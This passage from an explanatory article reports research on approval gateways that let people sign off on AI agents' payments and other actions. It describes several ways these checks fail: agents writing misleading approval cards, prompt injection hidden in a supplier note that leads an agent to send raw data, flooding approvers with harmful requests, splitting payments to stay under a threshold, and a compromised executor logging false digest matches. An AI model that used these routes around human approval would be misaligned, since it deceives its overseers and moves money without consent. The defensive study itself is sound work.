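Four attacks changed something after the approval, for example by replacing the arguments or reusing the approval. As the researchers expected, these attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and never against the full gateway.

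Forged descriptions work before the approval, so binding alone doesn't stop them. Here is how often they succeeded in the AgentDojo trials:

| Simulated approver | Card written by the agent | Card written by the gateway, with the agent's explanation | Card written by the gateway, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| compares the whole card with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

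The remaining 0.03 came from actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. A card from a trusted program is a large improvement, but only for an approver who reads the trusted part. Removing the agent's explanation protects approvers who don't. Removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of the 15 language models tested as approvers. The study did not measure the effect on people.

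A card can also mislead by leaving things out. When the card showed only the payee and the amount, as a bank's confirmation might, attacks with honest descriptions succeeded 20% of the time against the approver that read the prominent fields, compared with 6% when it showed everything. In a separate test of a widely used toolkit for connecting agents to tools, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both ran after the approver accepted.

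To avoid this, the gateway requires different manifests to produce different cards. It lists every recipient in the title, makes hidden characters visible, and keeps the agent's explanation in a closed box labeled as untrusted. The company has to trust the code that draws the card as much as the code that compares the digests.

### How well the manager judged

An approver can see the exact action and still approve something harmful, because the reason to refuse may lie in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Following instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and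 nothing in the request shows what is wrong. Including a digest of the file in the manifest would tie the approval to the file's exact contents but wouldn't show where they came from.

Unlike the gateway trials, this study tested people, with 80 volunteers each using one of four approval screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
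|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

An approval hash roughly covers the exact arguments, and people who saw those arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Their screen didn't show the user's restriction, so some of their errors came from missing information rather than poor attention. The two most detailed screens were also the most tiring to use.

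The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. The evidence is weakest for the difference between the last two screens. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, each screen led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

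An agent can also make up for a careful approver by asking more often. If the approver wrongly accepts each harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an approver has a 20% chance of approving each harmful request, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 20% for one request, 49% for three and about 99.9% for thirty. Kodathala and colleagues tested this kind of flooding with up to 30 harmful requests in a session. Without limits on requests, it succeeded every time against the simulated approver that overlooked some differences. With the gateway's limits on, which include one open request per session and a lockout after three refusals, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Every payment released this way would have a genuine approval and a matching hash.

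Most runtimes lack even these limits. In all seven measurable cases, nothing restricted the number of open requests, and in five runtimes the model could create 20 in a single turn.

Asking for approval less often may keep approvers alert, but it also lets more actions through without approval. In a simulation of approvers who tire over a session, 35% of attacks succeeded when the system asked about every action and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In the second case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't establish how often to ask.

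The benefit of a limit on totals is clearer. When the policy required approval only for payments above a certain amount, an agent could send 500 dollars without approval by making ten payments of 50 dollars. This worked every time when there was no limit on the total, and adding a limit always prevented it.

### Whether the executor is honest

The executor itself reports that the digests matched. An attacker who controls the executor can skip the comparison, send 4,800.00 EUR with the company's bank credential and write "a41f… matched" in the log. The manager's phone can't prevent this, because it signs the approval but takes no part in the payment.

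The phone also had no measurable advantage over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine, either in the scripted trials or in any AgentDojo comparison. Kodathala and colleagues report this as a negative result, but the trials couldn't have shown an advantage because their attacker never controlled that machine's display.

A phone should help when an attacker can change what the agent's machine displays or confirm an action there without the user. A trial would have to allow one of these attacks to show a benefit. The researchers consider a phone worthwhile when the agent's machine may be compromised or when somebody may need proof. None of the trials tested a dishonest gateway, and the formal proofs assume that the gateway is honest.

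Protection against a dishonest executor must come from someone who doesn't depend on it. If the bank verifies the manager's signature on the exact payment, the executor can't use an approval for 480.00 EUR to pay 4,800.00 EUR. If the bank doesn't offer this, an auditor can compare the bank statement with the signed approvals and find any payment without a matching approval, but only after the money has left the account.
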